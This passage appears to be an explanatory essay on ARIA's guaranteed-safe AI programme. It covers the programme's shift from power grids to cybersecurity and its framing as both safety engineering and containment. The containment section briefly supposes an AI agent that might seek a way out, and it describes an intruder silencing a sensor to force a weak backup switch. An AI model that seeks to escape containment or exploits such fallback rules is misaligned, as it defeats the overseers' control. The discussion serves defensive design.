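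ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for AI in physical systems such as grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan rested on the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI, meaning AI with both beneficial and dangerous uses, might not become openly available. ARIA said progress had disproved this. Existing projects were to run to their planned end.

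Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, restated the plan in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. She attributes the changes both to the pace of AI progress and to governments having become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. The programme was originally meant to help build that agreement, but it now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

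None of these reasons is a judgement about which field's record predicts better. ARIA did not report that a guarantee for a grid had failed, and it says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged. The revised thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. Dalrymple's point about faster feedback relates to one of the deciding features, the chance to learn from failure, but he was talking about how soon the programme could have an effect.

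Because of the change, most of the programme's early test cases will be software under attack, where the security record already fits well. They will provide much less evidence about whether a world model of a grid stays accurate while an AI system runs the grid.

The revised thesis addresses a weakness that both records share, which is that many past guarantees failed because of their specifications or assumptions. As AI systems take over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these, which people will still have to check. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, which seems a sensible use of the money given those past failures. Ammann leaves open how much the tools can achieve, because that depends on how reliable the AI systems that help run them turn out to be.

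### Safety engineering and containment

Ammann has described the approach in the language of both fields. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI" and also a "high security containment solution". On Anthropic's scale, ASL-4 is a level for models that need very strong safeguards.

She talks about safety engineering when she explains the specification, which lists the states a system must not enter and doesn't try to capture everything people value. Hazard analysts have long worked this way. She talks about containment when she describes the agent, which might be looking for a way out. A team can use both approaches by choosing what to prevent as a safety engineer would, then attacking its own safeguards as a security engineer would.

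The two approaches can still give conflicting advice, for instance about what to do when a signal disappears. A safety engineer would have the grid switch to its backup controller if an important sensor goes silent, in case the sensor has failed. An intruder who knows this rule can silence the sensor and force the switch when the backup is weakest. If the engineers keep the AI in charge to prevent this, they take a serious risk whenever the sensor really has failed. The safer solution is a backup that can cope whenever the switch happens. To guarantee that, the verifier has to check the backup from every state in which an intruder could trigger the switch, including states that would almost never coincide with an ordinary sensor failure.
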